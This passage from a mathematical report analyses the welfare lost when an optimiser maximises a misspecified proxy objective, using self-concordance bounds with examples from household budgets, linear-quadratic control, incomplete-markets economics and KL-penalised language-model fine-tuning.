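and an evaluator measures the curvature at every multiple of 0.1. Each measurement gives 1.395. The evaluator concludes that M is zero and Q is exact. But halfway between these points the curvature is 0.605, and the true M is 24.8. At a = 0.1 the loss is 0.005 and Q is 0.0036, so the loss is 40 per cent higher than the "exact" estimate, because of a ripple that never changes U by more than 0.0002. Samples can still reveal a problem. If m at the peak is known and the sampled changes in curvature already put h above ½, no better computation of M will produce a guarantee.

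### The radius is conditional on the true objective

Both m and M describe true welfare U, but the designer of an AI system usually has only the learned proxy V. The neural-network methods described above require a function's weights, so they apply only to V. Their bounds carry over to U only with further assumptions about the error e. If the second derivative of e is at most K in every direction, the curvature of U is at least that of V minus K, and the third-derivative bound for U is at most the sum of the bounds for V and e. The designer cannot determine K or the third derivative of e by inspecting V.

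The requirement is easier to meet in statistics, where Spokoiny's theorems originate. The true objective there is an expected log-likelihood, and the error is sampling noise. With n observations and p parameters, the curvature and the third derivative both grow in proportion to n, but the slope of the noise grows only like √(pn), so h is of order √(p/n). Spokoiny describes the requirement as an effective number of parameters smaller than the effective sample size. A statistician can reduce h by collecting more data, but this isn't possible with a fixed proxy, which has no sample size.

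The guarantee is therefore conditional and should be stated with the assumed values of m and M. It can also be used in reverse, to find how much the curvature of true welfare can vary while the guarantee still holds. Suppose small experiments around x̂ give a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 in every direction. The loss is guaranteed to be within 10 per cent of Q̂ if ĥ ≤ 0.2, which requires M ≤ 2 within 0.133 of x̂. The curvature of true welfare could then change by at most 0.27 over that distance. The experiments can't confirm this limit, but someone who knows the domain may be able to judge whether it is plausible.

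## The guaranteed radius from self-concordance

The plain normalised error h takes its constants from the worst directions and can change when the units of a single coordinate change. The weighted version h_H doesn't depend on units, but its third-derivative bound still has to hold throughout a region, and many familiar objectives have no bound that holds everywhere. For example, the third derivative of ln x is 2/x³, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

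The curvature of ln x, 1/x², also grows near zero. Self-concordance uses this by bounding the third derivative at each point in terms of the curvature there. *Generalized Self-Concordant Functions* (Sun and Tran-Dinh, 2017) recounts that Nesterov and Nemirovskii introduced the condition in the early 1990s because the usual assumptions behind Newton's method fail for logarithmic functions near the edge of their domain.

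### A third-derivative bound that doesn't depend on coordinates

Let f = −U, which is convex when U is concave. For a displacement v, write D²f[v,v] and D³f[v,v,v] for the second and third derivatives of f along v. In the form that Hildebrand (2020), in *Optimal step length for the Newton method near the minimum*, uses, f is self-concordant if

|D³f[v,v,v]| ≤ 2(D²f[v,v])^(3/2)

at every point and for every v. Doubling v multiplies both sides by eight, which is the reason for the power 3/2. A change of coordinates leaves both sides alone, since they are derivatives along the same physical displacement. The 2 is a convention that makes −ln x satisfy the condition with equality.

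The self-concordance inequality depends on the units of welfare. If we measure U in cents instead of dollars, the left side grows a hundredfold and the right side a thousandfold. So we include a constant σ and require |D³f[v,v,v]| ≤ 2σ(D²f[v,v])^(3/2). Multiplying U by s divides σ by √s.

The matching measure of error is the Newton decrement

λ = (aᵀĤ⁻¹a)^½,

written α̂ in the previous section, so that Q̂ = λ²/2. The product σλ is a pure number even when welfare has units, and it takes over the role of h.

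### Bounding the loss from both sides

Take σ = 1. A linear error with slope a costs as much as the actual error, so we can use the path formula

loss = ∫₀¹ t w(t) dt, where w(t) = aᵀH(x_t)⁻¹a.

The optimum moves with velocity v = H(x_t)⁻¹a, so w = D²f[v,v]. As t grows, w changes only because the curvature changes, and w's rate of change is −D³f[v,v,v]. Self-concordance bounds the magnitude of this rate by 2w^(3/2), or equivalently, 1/√w changes by at most 1 per unit of t.

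At the proxy's end of the path, w = λ². Going back from there to stage t, 1/√w can have changed by at most 1 − t, so

λ²/(1 + (1 − t)λ)² ≤ w(t) ≤ λ²/(1 − (1 − t)λ)².

The upper limit requires λ < 1. Multiplying by t and integrating gives

λ − ln(1 + λ) ≤ loss ≤ −λ − ln(1 − λ).

This holds in any number of dimensions. In one dimension, w is a² divided by the curvature at x_t. For other values of σ, λ becomes σλ and both bounds are divided by σ².

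| σλ | Lowest loss/Q̂ | Highest loss/Q̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 0.135 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 3.46 |

The loss is therefore within 10 per cent of Q̂ up to about σλ = 0.135. The upper bound must become infinite at σλ = 1, because the function U(x) = ln x has a decrement of exactly 1 at every point and never reaches a maximum. An evaluator who measures a decrement of 1 can't rule out that welfare keeps rising forever.

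*Beyond Averaging in John Ellipsoid Approximation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of functions, proving the bounds for minus the logarithm of a determinant and citing Nesterov's 2018 textbook for the general case. Its bounds limit the change in f in terms of the distance moved, again measured by the curvature at the starting point. A step of length r can therefore gain at most λr − r + ln(1 + r), and maximizing this over r gives the welfare-loss bound.

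If we know the curvature at x* instead, we can start from the other end of the path, where w = α² with α = (aᵀH⁻¹a)^½. For σ = 1 the upper bound becomes

loss ≤ α/(1 − α) + ln(1 − α).

This bound stays within 10 per cent of Q only up to α = 0.069, about half the previous radius, because the path formula gives more weight to the later stages. At α = 0.5, the loss can be 2.45 times Q.

These radii are only slightly larger than those from a third-derivative bound. In coordinates where the curvature at the peak is 1, self-concordance with σ = 1 allows a third derivative of up to 2 at the peak, so h_H is about 2α. The earlier limit of h_H = 0.127 then corresponds to α = 0.064, compared with 0.069 here. In practice, self-concordance is easier to use because we no longer have to choose a region or raise M to cover all of it.

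We also can't improve the bounds without assuming more. For U(x) = ln x − x, a linear error with slope a moves the optimum from 1 to 1/(1 − a), and the loss is a/(1 − a) + ln(1 − a). This equals the lower bound in λ when a is positive and the upper bound when a is negative. Other standard inequalities for self-concordant functions do have slack, including one that compares whole curvature matrices. If two points are a distance r below 1 apart, measured by the curvature at the first, this inequality limits the change in curvature to a factor between (1 − r)² and 1/(1 − r)². Hildebrand shows that relying on it makes a class of algorithms too cautious, because it limits the decrement before a full Newton step to 0.229, while an exact worst-case analysis allows 0.394.

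### Two goods of very different size

Suppose that

U(x₁, x₂) = 0.99 ln x₁ + 0.01 ln x₂ − x₁ − x₂,

so the best quantities equal the weights, 0.99 and 0.01. An error with slope aᵢ on good i changes the best quantity from wᵢ to wᵢ/(1 − aᵢ). The proxy therefore has an optimum as long as each slope is below 1.

At the peak, the curvature is 1/wᵢ, or 1.01 for the large good and 100 for the small one. The third derivatives are 2.04 and 20,000. The plain radius m²/(2M) uses the large good's curvature for m and the small good's third derivative for M. It comes to about 0.000025, which is about 40,000 times too small.

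A term w ln x has self-concordance constant σ = 1/√w. Sun and Tran-Dinh prove that a weighted sum of self-concordant functions is self-concordant with the largest of the terms' constants, which here is 1/√0.01 = 10. The path argument guarantees an optimum when σα < 1, which here means α < 0.1. Since α² = 0.99a₁² + 0.01a₂², this allows a slope of 1 on the small good but only 0.1 on the large one.

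| Condition | Slope allowed on the small good alone | Slope allowed on the large good alone |
|---|---|---|
| m²/(2M) | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| Third derivative, in curvature-weighted units | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Self-concordance, σ = 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Self-concordance, with each good's own σ | 1 | 1 |
| True limit | 1 | 1 |

Much of the improvement comes from the weighting, which alone raises the radius for the small good to 0.12. Self-concordance increases it by another factor of eight, because the third-derivative method must account for how fast the third derivative grows as x₂ falls.

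The limit of 0.1 for the large good is still ten times too strict, because the constant σ = 10 comes from the small good, which an error on the large good alone doesn't affect. The derivation used the third derivative only along v, the direction in which the optimum moves. If v involves only the large good, σ = 1/√0.99 is enough, and the guarantee extends to the true limit.

The same adjustment matters when welfare is an average over many people. Let U be the average of ln xᵢ − xᵢ over a million people. Each term has weight one millionth, so σ = 1,000 for the whole function. Suppose the proxy overstates everyone's marginal benefit from consumption by the same amount ε, before averaging. Then α = ε, and σ = 1,000 guarantees that the proxy has an optimum only for ε below 0.001. This error moves everyone's consumption together, and along that direction σ = 1, so the guarantee extends to all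 ε below 1, which is the true limit. The larger constant is needed only when the errors are concentrated on a few people.

An evaluator who has information only at x̂ faces a different limit. For the small good, σλ = a₂/(1 − a₂), which reaches 1 at a₂ = 0.5. When the slope a₂ exceeds 0.5, the upper bound in λ is uninformative, even though x* exists and the bound in α, which uses the curvature at x*, equals the exact loss.

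### Self-concordance from m and M

If the curvature of U is at least m in every direction and M bounds its third derivative, U is self-concordant in the same region. For any v,

|D³f[v,v,v]| ≤ M‖v‖³ and D²f[v,v] ≥ m‖v‖².

Eliminating ‖v‖ gives σ = M/(2m^(3/2)). Since λ is at most ‖a‖/√m, σλ ≤ h/2, so the loss is within 10 per cent of Q̂ for h up to 0.269. This m must hold all the way from x* to x̂, whereas the earlier threshold of h = ½ used only the curvature at x*.

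The formula can give a constant much larger than necessary. With the values at the peak of the two-good objective, it gives σ = 9,850 instead of 10. The converse is false, because that objective is self-concordant for all positive quantities but has neither a positive m nor a finite M over all of them.

Logistic regression is a practical case of the conversion. It fits the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by minimising an average of terms ln(1 + exp(−u)), where u depends linearly on the parameters. These terms aren't self-concordant, but adding a quadratic penalty (γ/2)‖x‖² bounds the curvature from below. According to *Generalized Self-Concordant Analysis of Frank-Wolfe algorithms* (2020), the penalised objective is self-concordant with a constant equal to the length of the longest data vector divided by √γ. This constant is 2σ in the convention used here. With data vectors of length at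 most 1 and γ = 0.0001, σ is 50, and the upper bound on the loss requires λ < 0.02. Marteau-Ferey, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *Globally Convergent Newton Methods for Ill-conditioned Generalized Self-concordant Losses*, mention that γ can be as small as 10⁻¹² in modern machine learning, which would make σ half a million for the same data vectors.

### The generalised form

Bach (2009), in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, removed the need for the penalty by changing the power. Far from zero, the curvature and the third derivative of ln(1 + exp(−u)) both shrink roughly like exp(−|u|). The curvature to the power 3/2 shrinks faster, so no σ works. But the third derivative never exceeds the curvature itself. The generalised condition, for a function φ of one variable, is

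|φ‴| ≤ Rφ″,

with R = 1 for the logistic function. It means that ln φ″ changes by at most R per unit of distance, so the curvature can change by at most a factor of exp(R) over a distance of 1. In several dimensions the factor for a displacement v is exp(R‖v‖).

Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, note that the condition extends to all generalised linear models. Marteau-Ferey and colleagues add softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two categories and has a loss containing the log-sum-exp function ln Σ exp(uᵢ). Ostrovskii and Bach's *Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (2018) is related work in statistics.

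Statisticians wanted this because the usual analysis of logistic regression needs a positive m, which exists only if u stays within known limits. If u can be anywhere between −10 and 10, the curvature can be as low as 0.000045, and any bound that divides by m is almost useless. Bach's analysis does not need a uniform lower limit on the curvature. Also, if several functions satisfy his condition with the same R, any weighted average of them does too, whereas an average of n self-concordant functions can have a σ that is √n times larger.

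The drawback is that R depends on the units of the outcome. As Bach points out, his results aren't invariant under a change of coordinates and still require positive curvature at the point of interest. The resulting bounds on the loss again involve the least curvature. For a generalised self-concordant function with a quadratic penalty of weight γ, Marteau-Ferey and colleagues prove that the loss is between half and twice Q̂ (λ²/4 to λ²) when λ ≤ √γ/(7R). A factor of two is adequate for showing that an algorithm converges, but it is loose for estimating a welfare loss.

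We can avoid the units by applying the condition to a different function. Let φ(t) be the highest value of U + te, the quantity written W(t) in the path formula. Its argument t runs from 0 to 1 whatever the units of the outcome, so R becomes a pure number. If |φ‴| ≤ Rφ″, then φ″(t) is at most φ″(0)exp(Rt), and since the loss is ∫₀¹ tφ″(t) dt,

loss ≤ φ″(0) ∫₀¹ t exp(Rt) dt = φ″(0)·[e^R(R − 1) + 1]/R².

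In this formula e^R is the exponential of R, not the objective error. Replacing R by −R gives the lower bound, φ″(0)·[1 − e^(−R)(1 + R)]/R². For a linear error φ″(0) = aᵀH⁻¹a = 2Q, so the loss is within 10 per cent of Q for R up to 0.142. At R = 1 the loss lies between 0.53Q and 2Q, and at R = 2 between 0.30Q and 4.2Q.

Unlike the bound from standard self-concordance, this one is finite for every R, but it grows almost exponentially. At R = 4 it allows a loss of 20 times Q. A loss this large can occur when U(x) = x − x ln x. A linear error with slope a then moves the optimum from 1 to exp(a), and φ(t) = exp(ta), so R = |a|. The loss is exactly exp(a)(a − 1) + 1, which equals the upper bound when a is positive.

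The objective x − x ln x is neither self-concordant near zero nor generalised self-concordant, yet its φ satisfies the generalised condition everywhere. Sun and Tran-Dinh's theory explains how this can happen. They consider the family of conditions |φ‴| ≤ Rφ″^(ν/2), in which ν = 3 is standard self-concordance and ν = 2 is Bach's form. Their theory also covers a function's conjugate, which gives the best attainable value for each added linear term. In one variable, a function with exponent ν has a conjugate with exponent 6 − ν. The function x ln x has ν = 4, so its conjugate has ν = 2. When the error is linear, φ is this conjugate evaluated along a line, so it also has ν = 2. Because 6 − 3 = 3, standard self-concordance carries over to φ unchanged.

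Log-sum-exp is another function of this kind. If φ(t) = ln Σ pᵢ exp(trᵢ), with probabilities pᵢ, then φ″ is the variance of r under a reweighted distribution, and φ‴ is the average cubed deviation from the mean of r under that distribution. No deviation can exceed the gap between the largest and smallest rᵢ, so R is at most that gap. The proxy's optimal value takes this form for a language-model policy with a KL penalty.

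### Which objectives qualify

The constants below apply to U itself, with x restricted to the range from x_min to x_max where a limit is necessary.

| True objective U | Smallest σ | Smallest R |
|---|---|---|
| Concave quadratic | 0 | 0 |
| w ln x − x | 1/√w | 2/x_min |
| −1/x − x | 1.06√x_max | 3/x_min |
| x − x ln x | 1/(2√x_min) | 1/x_min |
| x − exp(x) | ½exp(−x_min/2) | 1 |
| −ln cosh(kx)/k², for x between −ρ and ρ | k sinh(kρ) | 2k |
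| −x⁴ | none near the peak | none near the peak |

Among the power utilities that economists use, only the logarithm is self-concordant over all positive quantities. Let η be the percentage by which marginal utility falls when x rises by 1%, so that ln x has η = 1 and −1/x has η = 2. The smallest self-concordance constant σ that works at a given x is (η + 1)x^((η − 1)/2)/(2√η). It grows without limit as x increases if η is above 1, and as x approaches zero if η is below 1. On a bounded range the constants are often moderate. For −1/x − x, σ is 2.1 if x can't exceed 4 and 21 if x can't exceed 400.

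The ln cosh family from earlier in the report satisfies the generalised condition with R = 2k. Because R grows with k, the derivatives at the peak alone still don't give a radius.

Both conditions exclude a flat peak. Self-concordance limits how fast 1/√curvature can change with distance, so curvature can't fall to zero within a finite distance of a point where it is positive. Objectives with two separated peaks also fail because f has to be convex, and objectives with kinks fail because they have no third derivative at the kink. An optimum on the edge of the feasible set needs separate treatment, but this case can't arise if welfare falls without limit towards the edge, as ln x does at zero.

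When the formula for true welfare is unknown, σ is an assumption, just as M was. In the earlier example of small experiments around x̂, λ is 0.1, and guaranteeing that the loss is within 10 per cent of Q̂ requires σ ≤ 1.35. At σ = 1.35, x* is at most 0.116 from x̂, and the curvature of welfare could fall by a quarter over that distance. The third-derivative condition allowed a change of 0.27, so a domain expert has to make nearly the same judgement about true welfare under either condition.

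## Testing the estimate where the exact loss can be computed

When we know the true objective completely, we can compute the welfare loss exactly and compare it with Q and the guaranteed radius. How well Q and the radius do depends heavily on the problem and on how we measure the error.

### A budget divided by the wrong weights

Suppose an agent divides a fixed budget among several goods for a household and spends a fraction xᵢ of it on good i. The household has log utility,

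U(x) = Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ measure how much it values each good and add up to 1. Prices and the size of the budget only add a constant, because the quantity bought is xᵢ times the budget divided by the price, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Moving a little money from good i to good j changes utility by wⱼ/xⱼ − wᵢ/xᵢ per unit moved. At the best split this is zero for every pair of goods, so spending is proportional to value and xᵢ* = wᵢ. An agent that uses the wrong weights ŵᵢ spends x̂ᵢ = ŵᵢ for the same reason, and the loss is

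loss = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/ŵᵢ).

This sum is the KL divergence of the true weights from the assumed ones, which is the average log ratio of true to assumed weight, computed using the true weights. If the weights add up to C instead of 1, the loss is C times the divergence. A small loss can be read as a share of the budget, so a loss of 0.02 is equivalent to losing about 2 per cent of it.

To calculate Q for two goods, let w and x be the weight and share of one of them, and describe the outcome by its log-odds, θ = ln(x/(1 − x)). Then U = wθ − ln(1 + exp(θ)), and the objective error is (ŵ − w)θ, which is linear with slope a = ŵ − w. The curvature at the peak is w(1 − w), so

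Q = (ŵ − w)²/(2w(1 − w)).

The last column below uses the curvature at the agent's choice instead, ŵ(1 − ŵ), which gives the estimate written Q̂ earlier.

| True share | Assumed share | Exact loss | Q | Q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0204 | 0.0200 | 0.0208 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.204 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.182 | 0.026 | 2.45 |
| 0.05 | 0 | infinite | 0.026 | infinite |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.204 | 0.021 |

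Q is accurate to 2 per cent when the true split is even and the agent assumes 40:60. It fails when the agent badly undervalues a minor good. Each further tenfold cut in the assumed share adds about 0.11 to the loss, but Q barely changes because the assumed share can't fall more than 0.05 below the true share. If the agent omits the good, the household gets none of it and utility falls to minus infinity. Overvaluing a minor good tenfold does less harm than undervaluing one tenfold, and Q is then six times too high.

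The third-derivative radius predicts this failure well. For a true share of 0.05, the third derivative of U in log-odds is at most 0.0428 at any lower share, and m is 0.0475. The condition h ≤ 0.128 therefore guarantees 10 per cent accuracy as long as the agent understates the share by no more than 0.0068, which is close to the true limit of 0.0071. For two equally valued goods, the radius is much smaller than it could be, guaranteeing this accuracy only for errors up to 0.083 when the true limit is 0.21.

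We could also have used the share x itself as the outcome. Linear changes of coordinates don't affect Q, but this change is nonlinear. With a true share of 0.05 and an assumed share of 0.005, the slope of the error at x̂ is −9.0 and the curvature at x* is 21, so Q is 1.94, or 27 times the loss. But the logarithm is self-concordant, so the upper bound in σλ from the previous section applies in these coordinates, with σ = 1/√0.05. The bound is 0.0721, compared with an exact loss of 0.0712. For an assumed share of 0.0005, it is 0.183, compared with an exact loss of 0.182. The bound stays accurate even where Q is useless, but it requires knowing how small the smallest true weight is.

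A designer may know only how large the errors in the weights typically are. Suppose each assumed weight is the true one multiplied by an independent log-normal error, whose natural logarithm has mean zero and standard deviation s, and the agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1. At s = 1 a typical weight is wrong by a factor of 2.7, and at s = 3 by a factor of 20. With a very large number of goods, none of them dominant, the loss approaches

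s²/2,

which is 0.5 at s = 1 and 4.5 at s = 3. It is exactly quadratic in s however large s is. But Q, which measures the same errors by the differences ŵᵢ − wᵢ, approaches (exp(s²) − 1)/2. That is 0.86 at s = 1 and about 4,050 at s = 3. So "the loss is quadratic in the error" can be true at every size for one measure of error and badly wrong for another.

Large errors can also make harder optimisation counterproductive. In simulations of this problem with 1,000 randomly drawn budgets, average true utility rises with the proxy's ranking all the way to the top when s = 1. When s = 3, it rises until about the 95th percentile and then falls sharply, so an agent would do better by taking the budget at that percentile than the top-ranked one. This is probably because the assumed weights often include one close to zero when s = 3, and the top-ranked budgets spend almost nothing on that good.

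### A controller designed for the wrong system

An agent can also maximise the wrong objective because it misjudges how the world works. Linear-quadratic control is a standard case that engineers can solve exactly. A system's state changes linearly from one step to the next, random noise disturbs it, and the controller minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost. If the controller has the wrong model of these dynamics, it uses the right cost at each step but predicts the wrong long-run average.

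Take a system with a single state z, which changes to

2z + u + noise

at each step, where u is the control and the noise has variance 1. The cost per step is z² + u². Left alone, z doubles at every step. The best controller sets u = −kz for some constant k, called the gain, so the outcome to be chosen is k. The controlled system multiplies the state by c = 2 − k at each step and is stable if c lies between −1 and 1. The variance of the state then settles at 1/(1 − c²), and the average cost is

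J = (1 + k²)/(1 − c²) = 1/(1 − c) + 5/(1 + c) − 1.

True welfare is U = −J. Its optimum is k* = 1.618, where c = 0.382 and the cost is 4.236.

Now suppose the designer believes that the coefficient is 2 − ε instead of 2 and computes the best gain for that system. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the designer treats the estimated model as certain. For small ε the slope of the objective error is proportional to ε, and Q becomes 7.2ε². The exact losses are:

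| Error ε in the coefficient | Loss if underestimated | Loss if overestimated | 7.2ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | infinite | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Underestimating the coefficient makes the controller too weak. The loss can be written exactly as

loss = 5.24(k̂ − k*)²/(1 − ĉ²),

where k̂ is the chosen gain and ĉ = 2 − k̂. The numerator stays roughly quadratic in ε, but the denominator shrinks as the system approaches instability. It reaches zero at ε = 2 − √2, or 0.586, and beyond that the state grows without limit. Overestimating the coefficient makes the controller too strong, which also destabilises the system eventually, but only at an error of about 1.28.

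The formula 7.2ε² agrees with Q only for small errors. At ε = 0.5, Q is 704 when the slope is measured at k̂, because the true cost is very steep near the edge of stability. An evaluator who measured the slope by small experiments would therefore greatly overestimate the loss, while one who used 7.2ε² would underestimate it fivefold.

### What the theorems guarantee for the same system

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that the loss for any controllable system is at most a constant times ε², where ε bounds the error in both the matrix that multiplies the state and the matrix that multiplies the control. A system is controllable if its controls can move it from any state to any other. The constant depends on the system, and the theorem holds only while the bound on the loss is below the variance of the noise.

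Their main statement includes an unspecified universal constant, so it doesn't give a radius, but we can calculate one from the explicit steps of the proof. The proof first bounds the change in P, the matrix that gives the optimal cost (here the single number 4.236), by 1,084ε, whereas the actual rate of change is 3.8ε. It then bounds the change in the gain by about 1.09 million times ε, when the actual rate is 1.09ε. The loss depends on the square of the change in the gain, so this millionfold overestimate is squared. With a further overestimate in the last step, the loss bound becomes about 8 × 10¹⁴ε², which is below the noise variance only for ε under 3.5 × 10⁻⁸.

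A proof with so much slack can still be useful for other purposes. Mania and colleagues wanted to know how fast the loss shrinks as data accumulate, and they say they preferred a concise formula to a tighter one.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that if the error ε in the model is at most 1/(54‖P‖⁵), the loss is at most 142‖P‖⁸ε². The proof moves gradually from the true model to the estimated one and bounds the rate at which P changes by a function of P's size. The change in P then can't exceed the solution of a differential equation in one variable. Self-concordance limits changes in curvature in a similar way. The theorem requires only that some controller can stabilise the system, not that the system is controllable.

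For the example, this gives a radius of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and a coefficient of 15 million, whereas the true coefficient is 7.2. The radius is about 400 times larger than the earlier one but still about 43,000 times smaller than the error at which the system becomes unstable. According to Mania and colleagues, estimation error typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. If the constant in that relation were about 1, the designer would need roughly 100 observations to reduce ε to 0.1, where 7.2ε² is 11 per cent too low. Reducing ε to the guaranteed radius would take more than five billion observations.

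The bounds from earlier sections work much better on this one system. The cost J is convex in the gain, and its two fractions are self-concordant. When the designer underestimates the coefficient, c rises from 0.382 towards 1, and σ = 0.834 is enough over that range. At ε = 0.1, the self-concordance bounds on the loss are 0.058 and 0.090, and the exact loss is 0.081.

| Statement about underestimating the coefficient | Holds up to ε = |
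|---|---|
| Loss ≤ 8 × 10¹⁴ε² (Mania and colleagues) | 0.000000035 |
| Loss ≤ 1.5 × 10⁷ε² (Simchowitz and Foster) | 0.000014 |
| Loss guaranteed within 10 per cent of Q̂ by self-concordance | 0.04 |
| Exact loss within 10 per cent of 7.2ε² | 0.087 |
| Finite upper bound from self-concordance | 0.33 |
| Exact loss finite | 0.586 |

The comparison somewhat favors the self-concordance bounds over the theorems, because those bounds use the exact formula for J. Simchowitz and Foster cover every system with the same ‖P‖, in any number of dimensions, and also allow errors in the effect of the control. They also give a version of the condition that a designer can check from an estimated model and a limit on its error, whereas calculating σ = 0.834 requires the true model.

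No single radius can cover all systems, just as none covered every member of the ln cosh family. Mania and colleagues show this with a system in which the state keeps its value from step to step and the control has only a tiny effect, ε. If the designer estimates that effect as zero, the error is only ε, but the estimated system has no optimal controller.

Designers whose model error is too large for the quadratic theorems can use an earlier method by Dean and colleagues, which Mania and colleagues use for comparison. It produces a robust controller, one that tolerates any model error up to a stated size. Its guaranteed loss is proportional to ε instead of ε², but in the example the guarantee holds up to ε = 0.047, more than 3,000 times the limit of the better quadratic guarantee. In experiments, Dean and colleagues found that certainty equivalence needs a more accurate model than the robust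 controller but performs better once the model is accurate enough.

### An economy far from efficiency

Economists have also found the second-order formula accurate for losses that are not small. In *Efficiency Costs of Incomplete Markets*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Baqaee and Burstein (2025) estimate what households lose because they can't fully insure each other against changes in income. They measure this loss as the consumption that would be left over if households shared risk perfectly and everyone stayed exactly as well off as now.

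In the basic model, the exact loss depends on certainty equivalents. A household's certainty equivalent is the constant level of consumption that it would value as much as its actual, uncertain consumption. The loss is the logarithm of the certainty equivalent of total consumption divided by the sum of the households' certainty equivalents. It is expressed in log points, and a loss of 20 log points is about 18 per cent.

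The second-order formula adds up Harberger triangles. For each household and date, Baqaee and Burstein calculate the consumption tax that, in an economy with perfect insurance, would lead the household to choose its actual consumption. They multiply this implied tax by the resulting gap in the household's share of consumption, take half, and average over households, dates and possible histories. Q has the same structure. The implied tax corresponds to the gradient error a, the consumption gap corresponds to the displacement H⁻¹a, and the loss is half their product.

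The paper compares the exact and approximate losses in a Bewley economy, a standard model in which households face random incomes and can save or borrow only through a riskless bond. In its calibration, households can borrow up to five quarters' income, shocks to income are highly persistent, and the exact loss is about 20 log points. When the standard deviation of the quarterly income shocks is varied from about 0.05 to 0.25, the two losses are "visually identical" on the paper's graph. The paper calls the approximation "extremely accurate" even though the economy is far from efficient.

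They then tested a version for international trade on 15 simulated countries with random sizes and trade links, drawing shocks to productivity and to the implied taxes from log-normal distributions. The second-order formula stayed close to the exact loss even when the standard deviation of the shocks was around 0.6 and the loss approached 9 log points.

Why does the formula work so far from the optimum? A simplified case suggests an answer. Suppose there is one period, households are identical beforehand, and their consumption turns out to be log-normal, with variance v in its logarithm. With the utility function that Baqaee and Burstein use, the exact loss is

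100 × v/(2η) log points,

where η measures how willing households are to let consumption vary. The second-order formula gives the same number for any v, because it measures gaps in logarithms. At their value of η = 0.5, a loss of 20 log points corresponds to v = 0.2, or a typical deviation in consumption of about 45 per cent. Their full model is more complicated, but income in it is also log-normal, so consumption probably stays close enough to this case for the third-order terms to matter little. It is the same effect as in the budget problem, where the average loss was exactly s²/2 for errors of any size.

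Their theorem establishes only that the remaining error is of third order. It gives no constant and no radius within which the estimate is guaranteed. A designer who insisted on a guarantee could not use the formula for a loss of 20 log points, or even a much smaller one, although it is accurate in these simulations. The control example shows that a guaranteed radius can be thousands of times smaller than the range over which the quadratic estimate works, so an error falling outside the radius is not evidence that the estimate is wrong.

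Good results in simulations don't replace the guarantee, though. As with the ln cosh family, testing the control problem only with small errors would give little sign of the collapse at larger errors. Baqaee and Burstein varied the size of the shocks, the borrowing limit and the supply of bonds, so their results are reasonable evidence for economies like the ones they simulated. They are weaker evidence for an economy in which a few households consume almost nothing, the counterpart of the forgotten good.

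Applying the formula to real data also introduces errors unrelated to third-order terms. When Baqaee and Burstein shortened the simulated record to well under 100 quarters, the formula underestimated the loss, because the implied taxes start at zero by construction. When they allowed households to accumulate capital, the exact loss was 19 log points, but the formula approximated the loss with a fixed capital stock, which was 17. When they applied it to American households surveyed between 1999 and 2021, the estimate was 21 log points with a full set of household controls and about 27 when initial consumption was the only control. The choice of controls changes the estimate here far more than the quadratic approximation appears to.

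## Language-model policies trained with a divergence penalty

A language model answers a prompt by sampling, so the outcome it controls is a set of probabilities. Let π(y) be the probability that its policy π gives to response y. Developers usually begin with a reference policy π₀, a model they have trained to imitate good responses. They then train it further to earn a higher reward, and charge it for departing from π₀. For one prompt, with true reward r(y), the true objective is

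U(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

With many prompts, U is the average over them. This is the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses and use it in place of r. The penalty weight β has the same units as reward, so we can express every reward error as a multiple of β.

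Suppose the reward model gives response y a score of r(y) + e(y), where r(y) is the true reward and e(y) is the error. The error in the objective is Σ π(y)e(y), which is linear in the policy's probabilities π(y) however irregular e is, and all the objective's curvature comes from the penalty.

### The best policy and the exact loss

Consider the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

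where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the logarithm of π*, subtract it from ln π(y), and average over responses sampled from any policy π:

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π₀) − Σ π(y)r(y)/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

U(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. So π* is the unique maximiser, and any other policy π loses exactly β KL(π‖π*). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the best policy this way, without calculus. The argument needs Z to be finite, which holds when the number of possible responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove the formula for the loss. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) presents it as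 a special case of a 2022 result by O'Donoghue.

The proxy's optimum π̂ has r + e in place of r, so π̂(y) is proportional to π*(y) exp(e(y)/β), and

loss = β KL(π̂‖π*).

The reference policy affects this loss only through π*. Overestimating a response's score multiplies its probability, relative to that of a correctly scored response, by 2.7 if the error is β and by about 22,000 if the error is 10β.

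As before, a constant added to every response to a prompt does no harm, because it cancels when we normalise.

### The quadratic estimate is a variance

To find Q, add the error gradually. At stage t the best policy is π_t, proportional to π*(y) exp(te(y)/β). The best attainable value at that stage, written φ(t) in the section on self-concordance, is a constant plus β ln Σ π*(y) exp(te(y)/β). Its second derivative is the variance of e under π_t, divided by β. The path formula then becomes

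loss = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t Var_t(e) dt.

If the variance kept its initial value all the way along the path, the loss would be

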